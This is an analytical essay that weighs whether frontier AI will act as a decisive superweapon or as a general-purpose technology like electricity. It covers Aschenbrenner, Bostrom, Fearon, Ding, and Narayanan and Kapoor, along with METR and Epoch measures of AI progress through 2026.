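# Is frontier AI a superweapon or a general-purpose technology? The observable indicators and the evidence through 2026

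## The two hypotheses and what counts as evidence between them

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given date. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build most of them, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba compete with those companies. A single frontier model can write software, solve mathematical problems, translate and plan a long piece of work, whereas a narrow military AI system does one task, such as guiding a drone in its last seconds of flight. Strategists broadly agree that frontier models will affect the balance of power between states, but they disagree about how. Some expect advanced AI to act like a superweapon that lets whoever has it first overpower everyone else. Others expect it to act like electricity, which strengthened the countries that wired up their factories and cities, regardless of who built the first generator.

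Economists call inventions like electricity general-purpose technologies, a label that refers to the breadth of their uses (Bennett School, Cambridge, 2026). Such technologies can still be dangerous to those who lack them. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of the marine chronometer, a commercial navigation instrument that let European navies reach countries they had never been able to threaten. A superweapon would go further and give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for the owner to impose its will on all rivals. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage depends on circumstances (what would have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not be enough now) and that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction. A state that can wreck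 its rivals but cannot stop them from wrecking it in return does not have a decisive strategic advantage.

The disagreement matters because the two views call for different uses of the same resources. A denial strategy prioritizes keeping advanced AI from rivals, while a diffusion strategy prioritizes wide adoption at home and among partners. A chip in a giant training cluster cannot serve users in an allied country at the same time. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, describes the choices for the United States. "Sprinters", who expect human-level AI soon, would hoard chips, embargo China, rush visas to elite researchers and perhaps scrap a new fighter or attack submarine to pay for this. "Marathoners", who expect adoption sector by sector, would use the chips to run models for users, train a broad technical workforce and cultivate many partners,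 perhaps India above all. Webster warns that if the United States follows the sprinters and they are wrong, it will have misspent hundreds of billions of dollars while China cements its industrial dominance.

### Two worlds that could each turn out false

In a superweapon world, the first actor to reach some level of AI gains power that rivals cannot offset in time. Unless that level is specified, nobody can refute the claim that we live in such a world, because a believer can always reply that no one has reached the level yet. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" that specifies the level as the point at which AI systems can do most or all of the work of AI research. According to this doctrine, human researchers then no longer limit the pace of progress, so even a small lead keeps growing, and the leader uses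 it to build weapons and defences that rivals cannot counter.

With the level fixed there, the superweapon hypothesis is false if some actor automates its AI research and rivals still match its systems, or find a counter to them, before that actor can force anything on those rivals. There would also be strong evidence against it if one actor had such systems to itself for years and gained no unusual power over other states.

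In a general-purpose technology world, AI's strategic effect comes from wide adoption over years, and rivals reach similar capabilities soon enough to respond. This hypothesis would be wrong if a laboratory or state gained decisive power from a few data centres with hardly any adoption in the wider economy, or if the leader pulled ahead so fast that rivals' efforts to adopt and copy came too late. The hypothesis allows for very capable AI. Amadori and colleagues describe a "replacement doctrine" close to this world, and some of its adherents expect machines to take over nearly all human work but deny that this would let one country prevail over all the others.

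Classifying AI as a general-purpose technology does not decide between the two hypotheses, because a technology with many civilian uses could still give its first owner decisive power if it improved fast enough. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons, because AI is a general-purpose capability and states compete over its inputs: computing power, chip factories and talent. This argument has some force against arms control that counts and caps weapons.

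How capable AI becomes is only part of the question. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) separate two questions that people usually treat as one: whether AI reaches superintelligence, meaning that it far outpaces humans and can improve itself, and whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough. (Sullivan was US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025. Their third variable is whether China is racing for the frontier at all.) Superintelligence that is hard to copy would be close to the superweapon world. If it is easy to copy, the first country to reach it has only a brief advantage. If AI hits limits but remains hard to copy, the leader can stay ahead for years without ever being able to dictate terms. Sullivan and Feldman would extend export controls as far as they can be enforced when China is racing for a superintelligence that is hard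 to copy, but they think controls could in extreme cases backfire when AI is limited and easy to copy.

Even if rivals are only months from catching up, the leader might use those months to stop them. So rivals respond "in time" only if they can match or counter the leader before it can use its AI to compel them. The superweapon hypothesis is that the leader can do this first.

Both hypotheses assume that the owners of advanced AI keep control of it. Amadori and colleagues treat loss of control as a separate doctrine, under which it matters much less who builds advanced AI first.

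### The mixed world

AI could also be weapon-like in one domain, usually thought to be cyber operations, and ordinary everywhere else. In *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, written for an advocacy group, Mahmood (2026) calls new model releases national security events because the models can uncover thousands of software vulnerabilities, but also warns against fixating on cyber.

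Pruet and colleagues offer a different candidate in a thought experiment where, by 2030, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have gained a century's worth of progress, and missile submarines, whose deterrent value rests on being hard to find, might no longer be safe. That would be a weapon-like effect in one domain, but whether it would be decisive depends on the rest of the rival's arsenal. A mixed world becomes a superweapon world if the weapon-like domain is the one that protects a state's ability to retaliate and nothing else can take over that job. Otherwise, the state with the advantage has a formidable tool but still has to bargain.

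### How an observation counts

An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under that hypothesis. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. Here it is the probability of the observation in the superweapon world divided by its probability in the general-purpose technology world, and Bayes' rule gives the update:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

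Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 4 on the superweapon world, a probability of 20%, and then sees something three times as probable in that world as in the general-purpose technology world. Her odds triple to 3 to 4, and her probability rises to 3/7, or 43%. If the observation were instead three times as probable in the general-purpose technology world, her odds would fall to 1 to 12, or about 8%. The size of the change depends only on the ratio between the observation's probabilities in the two worlds, so 90% and 30% change her odds by the same factor as 3% and 1%.

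Now suppose a new model passes an examination that every model failed a year earlier. Steady gains on hard tests are expected in both worlds, so the result does little to distinguish them, however impressive it is. If the analyst puts the probability of this result at 95% in the superweapon world and 90% in the general-purpose one, the ratio is about 1.06, and her probability for the superweapon world rises from 20% to 21%.

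Much of the supposed evidence fits both hypotheses. In 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an essay, "AI as Normal Technology", that treats AI as a technology like electricity and the internet. Thompson (2026) recounts in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they consider investment bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and arms races between attackers and defenders normal for a new technology. If they are right, an AI bubble or a wave of AI hacking does little by itself to distinguish the hypotheses. Some reassuring facts also do little to distinguish them. Thompson notes that in May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's debut, economic growth was average and unemployment was under 5%. If AI becomes decisive only once it automates its own research, the economy could look just like that until shortly before then.

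Including the mixed world weakens the evidence further. Suppose the analyst divides her remaining 80% into 60% for the general-purpose technology world and 20% for the mixed one, and then an AI-run cyberattack cripples a well-defended government network. She thinks this had a 60% chance of happening in the superweapon world, 60% in the mixed world and 20% in the general-purpose one. The ratio against the general-purpose world alone is still 3, but against both alternatives, weighted by how likely she thought each was, it is only 2. Her probabilities for the superweapon world and the mixed world both rise to 33%. If she had ignored the mixed world and given the full 80% to the general-purpose one, she would have overestimated the probability of the superweapon world at 43%.

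AI's effect on AI research looks like a better indicator, since the dominance doctrine depends on it. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the study found that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier pace since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The ratio for this finding is probably above one, but a tool that makes researchers faster would also be unsurprising if AI is a general-purpose technology. A speed-up that rivals could not reproduce would be more surprising under that hypothesis.

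### What the two main yardsticks measure

Two measures of AI progress come up constantly in this debate. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, and by mid-2026 it drew on 41 of them. An index is useful because good models tend to all score near the top of any single benchmark within one to three years. Epoch uses the results of different models on the same tests to estimate how hard each test is, and a model earns a higher score by doing well on the harder ones.

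Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. A ten-point gain should mean about the same improvement anywhere on the scale, but other quantities won't necessarily change in proportion to the score. Highly specialised models can score low despite being very capable in their own field, which is a serious limitation when assessing AI's potential as a weapon. Epoch keeps a separate index for cyber skills. Developers can also tune models to the tests, and Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, do this more aggressively. If so, the scores understate how far those models trail the best closed ones.

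The time horizon comes from METR. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in the time it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. They had skilled people do a set of tasks against the clock, ran the models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each model:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

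Here, t is the human's time on the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. They found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

A five-hour horizon does not mean that a model works alone for five hours, or that it can take over any five-hour job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, need little background knowledge, and can be scored by a computer. In a note for METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors adds that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. He also reports that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR (2026) calculated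 in March that other reasonable choices of curve would cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

That suite had no task over 30 hours, and METR called readings above 16 hours unreliable. In November, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI that real research is far messier than the benchmark suggests, and that the tasks AI can manage there are far shorter.

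Even a perfect version of either measure would describe only one model at a time, and scores are likely to rise under both hypotheses. The gap between the leader and everyone else is better evidence of which hypothesis is right, provided it is clear which gap is meant.

### Leads in months, in capability and in effect

A lead in months is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. A lead in capability is the difference between the two sides' best models on the same day, measured for instance in ECI points. The two leads can move in opposite directions when the pace of progress changes. Suppose both sides gain 12 points a year and the follower is six months behind, which is a gap of 6 points. If progress then doubles to 24 points a year and the follower closes to four months behind, the lead in months has shrunk by a third, but the lead in capability has grown to 8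 points. The forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, relies on this effect when he argues that a lead of mere months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion.

A country leads in real-world effect when it can do things its rival can neither do nor prevent. This lead can be far smaller than its lead in capability. The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, calls a sliver of a lead in models militarily almost meaningless, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, similarly told Pruet and colleagues that the military impact depends mostly on assimilation. A country with second-best models and better adoption could even be ahead in effect. The true gap in capability may also be larger or smaller than public comparisons suggest, because China operates models it has not made public, according to a security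 specialist The Cipher Brief interviewed.

The superweapon hypothesis requires an AI capability that can take effect without those years of absorption. The most obvious one is breaking into software, because an attacker can use it without first building a factory or retraining a brigade.

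## The case that frontier AI will act as a superweapon

Most of the argument for the superweapon view is about how one side could get so far ahead that its rivals' defences no longer matter, and hacking comes in only late. The argument is older than today's AI models. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use its superior technology to stop anyone else from catching up. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, such as a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a machine. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" and defined it as an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination.

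Bostrom argues that the outcome depends on the gap between the first project and the second. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading guide to his book, reports his historical examples, in which the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Whether such a lead is enough depends on the speed of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Suppose the second project follows the same path as the first, six months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable.

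A capable AI doesn't give anyone a decisive advantage if everyone has it. KatjaGrace points out that the copies of an AI could together outperform the rest of humanity but be controlled by different parties, as new technologies usually are. In a guest contribution to the same guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that a small group could get far enough ahead. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought was conceivable but unlikely. Bigger budgets weaken this objection, since by the same arithmetic a project that spends $100 billion would need a 100-fold jump.

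### From automated research to a military lead

In his June 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner applied this reasoning to the United States and China. He argues that once AI can do AI research, a laboratory can run huge numbers of copies, which soon build superintelligence. Its owner then puts billions of artificial scientists and engineers to work on weapons, and Aschenbrenner expects them to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. As they solve robotics, factories without workers multiply, economic growth perhaps reaches tens of percent a year, and the leading country can produce billions of drones.

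Shortages of chips and electricity might slow this down, but Amadori and colleagues report that adherents expect AI to ease the shortages too, perhaps by designing faster chips. In a pitch to investors that Amadori and colleagues also quote, Anthropic claimed that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. By his figures, the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 dead and 31 tanks lost, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks lost on the Iraqi side. The coalition had guided munitions,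 early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights, all of which an Iraqi general could have understood.

For that to be true, the leader's weapons research has to go much faster than its rival's. Roughly:

lead in military technology = head start × (speed-up − 1)

The subtraction accounts for the rival's own progress at the ordinary pace. A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up, so a one-year head start is worth 9 years of military technology, a two-year head start is worth 18, and a three-year head start is worth 27. Only the upper end of Aschenbrenner's range reaches the Gulf War gap, unless the century of progress takes well under a decade. A six-month head start would need a 41-fold speed-up to be worth 20 years. METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up for Anthropic, and that was for AI research, where experiments run on computers, rather than for missiles or submarines.

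Even a large result from this formula represents only a lead in designs. In 1991 the coalition already had large numbers of weapons and trained crews, but it still spent months moving them to the Gulf and then bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war began. A leader in AI would have to test, build and deploy its new weapons before its head start ran out. It would also face better-prepared opponents than Iraq, some of them with nuclear weapons.

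The Gulf War does not support Aschenbrenner's claim about leads of only months. That claim relies on attacks the first superintelligent systems might carry out almost at once, such as hacking that shuts down a rival's armed forces, limited drone swarms that threaten its leaders and their families, or new bioweapons. This version of the argument requires far fewer factories, but it holds only if those attacks could disarm a major power.

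The superweapon case also depends on the head start surviving espionage. Aschenbrenner himself warned that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms, or even a finished automated researcher, and start its own intelligence explosion.

### Would nuclear deterrence fail?

Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones would sabotage weapons behind enemy lines, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

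In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish two kinds of advantage a state could gain over its adversaries. (Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is Google's former chief executive, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.) "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence still held, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would upend the nuclear balance too. It would require something like a "transparent ocean", in which submarines can no longer hide, or a missile defence that stops a retaliatory strike. They say only that AI might make such things possible, though they also compare a sole owner of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

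Aschenbrenner also differs from Hendrycks and colleagues on how rivals will behave. He wants the United States to win the race, whereas they expect other states to sabotage any project that gets close to winning, by hacking it or, at worst, by attacking its data centres. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The idea has a precedent in the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. But if sabotage is as easy as Hendrycks and colleagues believe, rivals can stop the leader in time, and frontier AI would not act as a superweapon, however powerful the finished system would have been. Sabotage may become harder, however. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI industry more resilient, which would make attacks on it less reliable.

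RAND's version of the superweapon is narrower. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI at or above human level across a wide range of mental work) might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon". His testimony draws on a RAND paper that he and Joel Predd published that February. His example is a first cyber strike so effective that the victim cannot retaliate in cyberspace, though it would still have its missiles. Wonder weapons are one of the five problems he lists. Under the next, he says that adopting a technology has historically mattered more than inventing it first, which is much closer to the general-purpose view. He treats the wonder weapon as a contingency, and in RAND's video of the testimony he urged the government to look for possible pathways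 to one by experimenting with AI.

In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection written for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon explains why a disarming strike would probably remain too risky. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at the same time, in thousands of uncertain steps, without having tested the whole operation. If a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each one, independently of the others, it has only about a 60% chance of sinking them all. It would need a 99.9% chance for each to have a 99% chance overall. A breakthrough in sensing could raise all ten chances together, as Aschenbrenner's argument assumes, but the attacker would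 still risk losing its cities if its first attempt failed.

The defender can also make the task harder. Fearon suggests decoys, stricter separation of nuclear command systems from outside networks, and weapons hidden in advance on the seabed or inside the attacker's own country. A colleague of his suggested moving missile submarines into Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where anti-submarine forces cannot follow. A cyberattack on command systems would probably disable them only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. An AI-driven economic boom would not help the attacker much either. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, but its nuclear forces make it very hard to invade.

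Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that can brainwash or extort a country's leaders. He also accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed if the targeted forces stay as they are, which gives their owners a reason to start changing them.

### Adaptation and the time it takes

Below the nuclear level, the main military objection is again that opponents adapt. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, another Perry World House essay, argues that this makes the first mover's gains easy to overstate. A competent enemy avoids being predictable, so even a perfect intelligence that chose the best available gamble would lose a good part of the time. Germany's conquest of France in 1940, for example, relied on a successful deception. If the French and British generals had seen through it sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the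 attacking army.

Weisiger's modern example is Ukraine, where both sides have answered drones with jamming and simple nets. Any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes an obvious target for the other, so an army that relied on AI would have to keep replacing its key equipment and could fight only as fast as its factories allowed. Weisiger thinks AI is most likely to outperform people by a wide margin in cyber operations, but he notes that Russia has had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine and has not disabled the country. Winning the war may also not be enough. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the kind of government it wanted.

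Adaptation takes time, though, and a fast takeoff might not leave any. Russia and Ukraine can keep countering each other's drones because neither develops weapons ten times faster than the other. If one of them made a decade of progress in a year, the other would be putting up nets against drones that its enemy had already replaced.

This reply works well against an opponent who starts adapting after the takeoff begins, but it is much weaker against the measures Fearon describes, because most of them don't need advanced AI and a worried government can start on them now. Similarly, Christiano wrote in 2014 that a very fast change in capability would be most likely to be decisive if it surprised most of the world. A short takeoff also leaves the leader little time to build weapons and train people, which again favours hacking.

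Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes the technology writer Dan Wang, who doubts that the leader would keep a monopoly on superintelligence for long. He argues that Chinese laboratories follow American ones closely, so unless the advantage is decisive immediately, the United States may lose its monopoly as it did with the atomic bomb. The atomic monopoly lasted four years, during which the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe.

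The superweapon view is most plausible for cyber operations, and against countries that have no nuclear weapons or have done little to prepare. Against a prepared nuclear power, the leader in AI would need several breakthroughs at once, and they would all have to work the first time.

### What the view predicts

People who expect frontier AI to act as a superweapon can reasonably discount unimpressive military AI and slow economic growth as evidence against their view until AI does most of the work of AI research. After that point, they can still discount some restraint by the leading group. According to KatjaGrace, Bostrom thought human groups were less likely than a superintelligence to use a decisive advantage to take over, so a leader that conquers nobody might still have been able to do so.

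The strongest evidence against the superweapon view would still be rivals keeping pace after the leader has automated its research. The behaviour of rival governments is weaker evidence, because governments can be wrong about AI too.

| Step in the argument | What an observer should see | What should count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Once AI does most of the research, progress becomes several times faster and keeps accelerating with each new model | Progress speeds up once and then levels off because chips or experiments hold it back |
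| The lead | The leader pulls further ahead in capability, and rivals cannot close the gap by copying or theft | Rivals match each new model within months, even after the leader has automated its research |
| Control | The leader or its government keeps the best systems for itself | The leader sells its best systems widely, and buyers in rival countries gain about as much from them |
| Weapons | New weapons go from design to deployment in months | AI-made designs wait years for tests, factories and trained crews |
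| Cyber operations | One state repeatedly disables well-defended networks, and its victims can neither recover quickly nor hit back | Defenders with slightly older models fix flaws before attackers can do lasting damage |
| Nuclear forces | Submarines and mobile launchers become easier to track, faster than their owners can find new ways to hide them | Decoys, dispersal and isolated command systems keep defeating the best AI-assisted searches |
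| Rival governments | Rivals threaten or sabotage the leading project as it approaches automated research | Rivals know how advanced the leading project is and leave it alone |

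## The case that frontier AI is a general-purpose technology

The superweapon argument holds only if a country can turn a head start in AI research into power over other states before they catch up. People who compare AI to electricity think this will take too long, because a country has to change its firms, agencies and armed forces before it gets much out of a new technology. By then, they expect its rivals to have similar models and to be making similar changes.

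### Inventing a technology and spreading it

The historical argument comes mainly from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that economic leadership has gone to the countries that spread general-purpose technologies fastest, even when others were ahead in inventing them. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers and used machine tools in more industries. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan's dominance in consumer electronics and semiconductors would let it overtake the United States. Japan never did, and Ding argues that this was because the United States was better at spreading computers through the rest of its economy.

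The theory holds that a general-purpose technology needs many competent engineers to adapt it to particular trades, while a country can often borrow the invention itself. Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told a US Senate committee that by one estimate 93% of productivity growth in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. He also argued that most observers overrate China, as they once overrated the Soviet Union, because they look at what it invents. On the 2020 Global Innovation Index, China's average rank for producing innovations was 13.8, close to the American 11.9, but its average rank for spreading them was 47.2, against 26.9 for the United States. These figures are too old to show where China stands now, but they illustrate what Ding would measure, which is how well a country spreads innovations.

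A simple sum shows when his theory should hold:

date of effect = date of access + time to adopt

Suppose country A gets a new model in January 2027 and needs five years to reorganise its economy around it. Country B gets an equally good model nine months later but needs only four years. B finishes in October 2031, three months before A. Now suppose AI makes adoption twelve times faster, so that A needs five months and B needs four. A finishes in June 2027, before B has the model. The country that adopts faster finishes first only if the time it saves is longer than the other country's head start.

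On a podcast by the think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding said that his book does not try to explain Britain's rise as a whole, only how technology made Britain the economic leader, if technology drove that rise. He has few industrial revolutions to study, and adoption took decades in all of them. He also told the Senate committee that his argument applies less to military power, where it may be right to look first at who innovates. That is a large concession, since the superweapon view is mostly about military power.

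### How electricity reached the armed forces

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, apply the theory to war. They argue that a general-purpose technology changes military power through many separate uses and after a long delay, and that much of its effect comes from making civilian industry more productive. The first practical dynamo for industry appeared in the 1870s, but manufacturers did not get the full benefit of electricity until the 1920s. Replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The big gains came once engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

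Armed forces electrified just as slowly. The French used searchlights when the Prussians besieged Paris in 1870, and navies later added electric gun controls and radio. By 1914, about half the ships in Britain's battle fleet could fire their guns together from a central trigger.

Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in 1904, during its war with Japan, but gained little from being first because its electrical industry was too weak to exploit electricity as broadly as Britain did. Ding and Dafoe calculate that Russia's electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

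Ding and Dafoe expect countries with a strong civilian AI industry to keep an advantage, whereas the political scientist Michael Horowitz suggested in 2018 that commercial AI might spread quickly to armed forces around the world and narrow the gaps between them. A general-purpose technology world can be very unequal, so either outcome would fit it, provided rivals have time to respond.

The history of general-purpose technologies also includes an example that fits this case less easily. During the First World War, British codebreakers read the Zimmermann telegram, a German offer of alliance to Mexico that helped bring the United States into the war. A small office had a major strategic effect through one application of electricity, although Britain still needed years of fighting and an ally's army to win.

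Pruet and colleagues, in their OpenAI paper of February 2026, argue that broad technological advances and long-run shifts in economic strength have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. Besides the marine chronometer, they mention the telegraph, which let commanders direct distant forces almost in real time, and the steamships and quinine that extended Europe's military reach. These examples show that broad technologies matter a great deal, but they are poor evidence that the weaker side will have time to respond, since most of the peoples whom European empires conquered did not have time.

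The paper leaves open gradual progress, abrupt progress, and "spiky AI" that is extraordinary in a few narrow areas, so it does not commit OpenAI to the general-purpose view. In *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, describes this wide uncertainty as itself a strategic risk.

### From a better model to more power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain why they expect AI to transform economies and societies over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building applications and adopting them, and later split adoption into early use and deeper adaptation. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrates the steps with software. Researchers develop a language model, a company builds a code editor around it, individuals start making simple apps with it, and eventually software becomes extremely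 personalised.

Each step between building a model and its widespread use can be slow for a different reason. A model can do well on tests and still be a poor basis for a product. A product then has to become reliable, which was slow for self-driving cars because developers had to improve them on real roads, where mistakes can kill people. Users need time to learn what a tool is good for. After that, organisations and laws have to change, often with the agreement of many parties who gain nothing from it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

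Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. An AI that designs a better missile has shown capability, but the design alone gives its owner little power. People also become more powerful as they use AI themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are few real-world tasks in which computers far outperform people, as they do in chess. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully beat trained human teams at forecasting geopolitical events.

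This is a good argument against the idea that the smartest system automatically prevails. It applies less well to a government that deliberately gives its AI money, access and machines. Fear of lawsuits, for example, slows a hospital far more than it slows an intelligence agency. Narayanan and Kapoor's analysis, the best-known statement of the general-purpose view, explicitly excludes military AI, which is the case that matters most here.

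### Does any threshold bring a lasting advantage?

In May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in the post "AGI is not a milestone" that no level of AI capability will lead to sudden impacts. If they are right, the first country to reach a given level gains a modest advantage that lasts only until others reach it, and must keep advancing to stay ahead.

Pruet and colleagues analyzed in 2026 how a state that is permanently behind in AI would respond to its rival's lead. The state can tolerate that lead, and would be worse off attacking, if AI's benefits grow gradually, but it has a much stronger reason to cripple the leader's AI if it expects the benefits to be abrupt and decisive. Gradual growth should therefore lead to less of the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect.

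Even if AI improves smoothly, its effects may change suddenly. Pruet and colleagues give the example of a military trap, a move that looks attractive unless the planner thinks, say, six steps ahead. A planner who can see only five steps ahead will fall for it, so a small improvement lets one side set traps that the other cannot avoid. This threshold is real, but the advantage lasts only until the other side can also see six steps ahead. It would refute the general-purpose view only if the better planner used the traps to win something permanent before then.

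### The "profoundly abnormal technology" reply

Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025 with an essay called "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology". A new AI model reaches hundreds of millions of people through an app they already have, whereas electricity needed wires, power stations and rebuilt factories. Unlike earlier technologies, AI may also come to improve itself by doing the research that produces better AI.

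Later critics have extended the objection. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, and she thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. But she denies that gradual effects would make AI continuous with past technologies. An EA Forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, points out that when machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that needed brains. If AI takes over that work too, it argues, even the Industrial Revolution is a poor guide. Both posts make a fair case against the word "normal", but their arguments don't imply that AI is a superweapon.

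Narayanan and Kapoor reply to Alexander that a company can deploy a new capability to everyone overnight, but it diffuses only as people use it for something that matters. Almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. AI also tends to speed up parts of a job that were not holding it back. If writing code takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes that part ten times faster, the whole project still takes 73% as long as before. The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet Prospect reports that it has 55% more radiologists than when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them.

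They argue that an AI that improves its own design still faces the same external bottlenecks. In September 2025 they also thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, a judgment that looks less secure after METR's study of Anthropic. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does get there.

The reply about organisations is convincing for hospitals, factories and most of an army, but much less so for an AI laboratory or a hacking unit. Both are small, do nearly all their work on computers and can change their methods without asking many other people. For the superweapon view to hold, only organisations like these have to move fast, at least until new physical weapons are needed.

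### What the view predicts

Narayanan and Kapoor make their position hard to refute. They call it a very weak, almost tautological claim, and say that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of it. They expected 2027 to look much like 2025, but decline to describe 2035 or 2045. But they want better measurements, and are developing a project to detect when AI agents become capable enough to transform particular fields.

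Fast adoption would count against their timescale of decades, but it would not by itself support the superweapon view. If firms and armies in rival countries all adopted AI within two years, nobody would have gained a decisive advantage.

| Where to look | What an observer should see | What should count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | AI makes researchers faster, but chips, experiments and data limit the gain, and rivals soon get a similar boost | Progress keeps accelerating over several generations of models in one laboratory, and rivals cannot reproduce it |
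| Organisations | Large organisations take years to change how they work, even when they have the best models from the first day | Hospitals, banks and ministries rebuild their work around new models within months |
| National gains | Countries with broad skills and good adoption gain most, sometimes with second-best models | The country with the best model gains far more than the others, although few of its firms use it |
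| Armed forces | Many modest improvements in logistics, intelligence and maintenance add up over years | One AI capability decides a conflict between major powers before most of the winner's forces have adopted AI |
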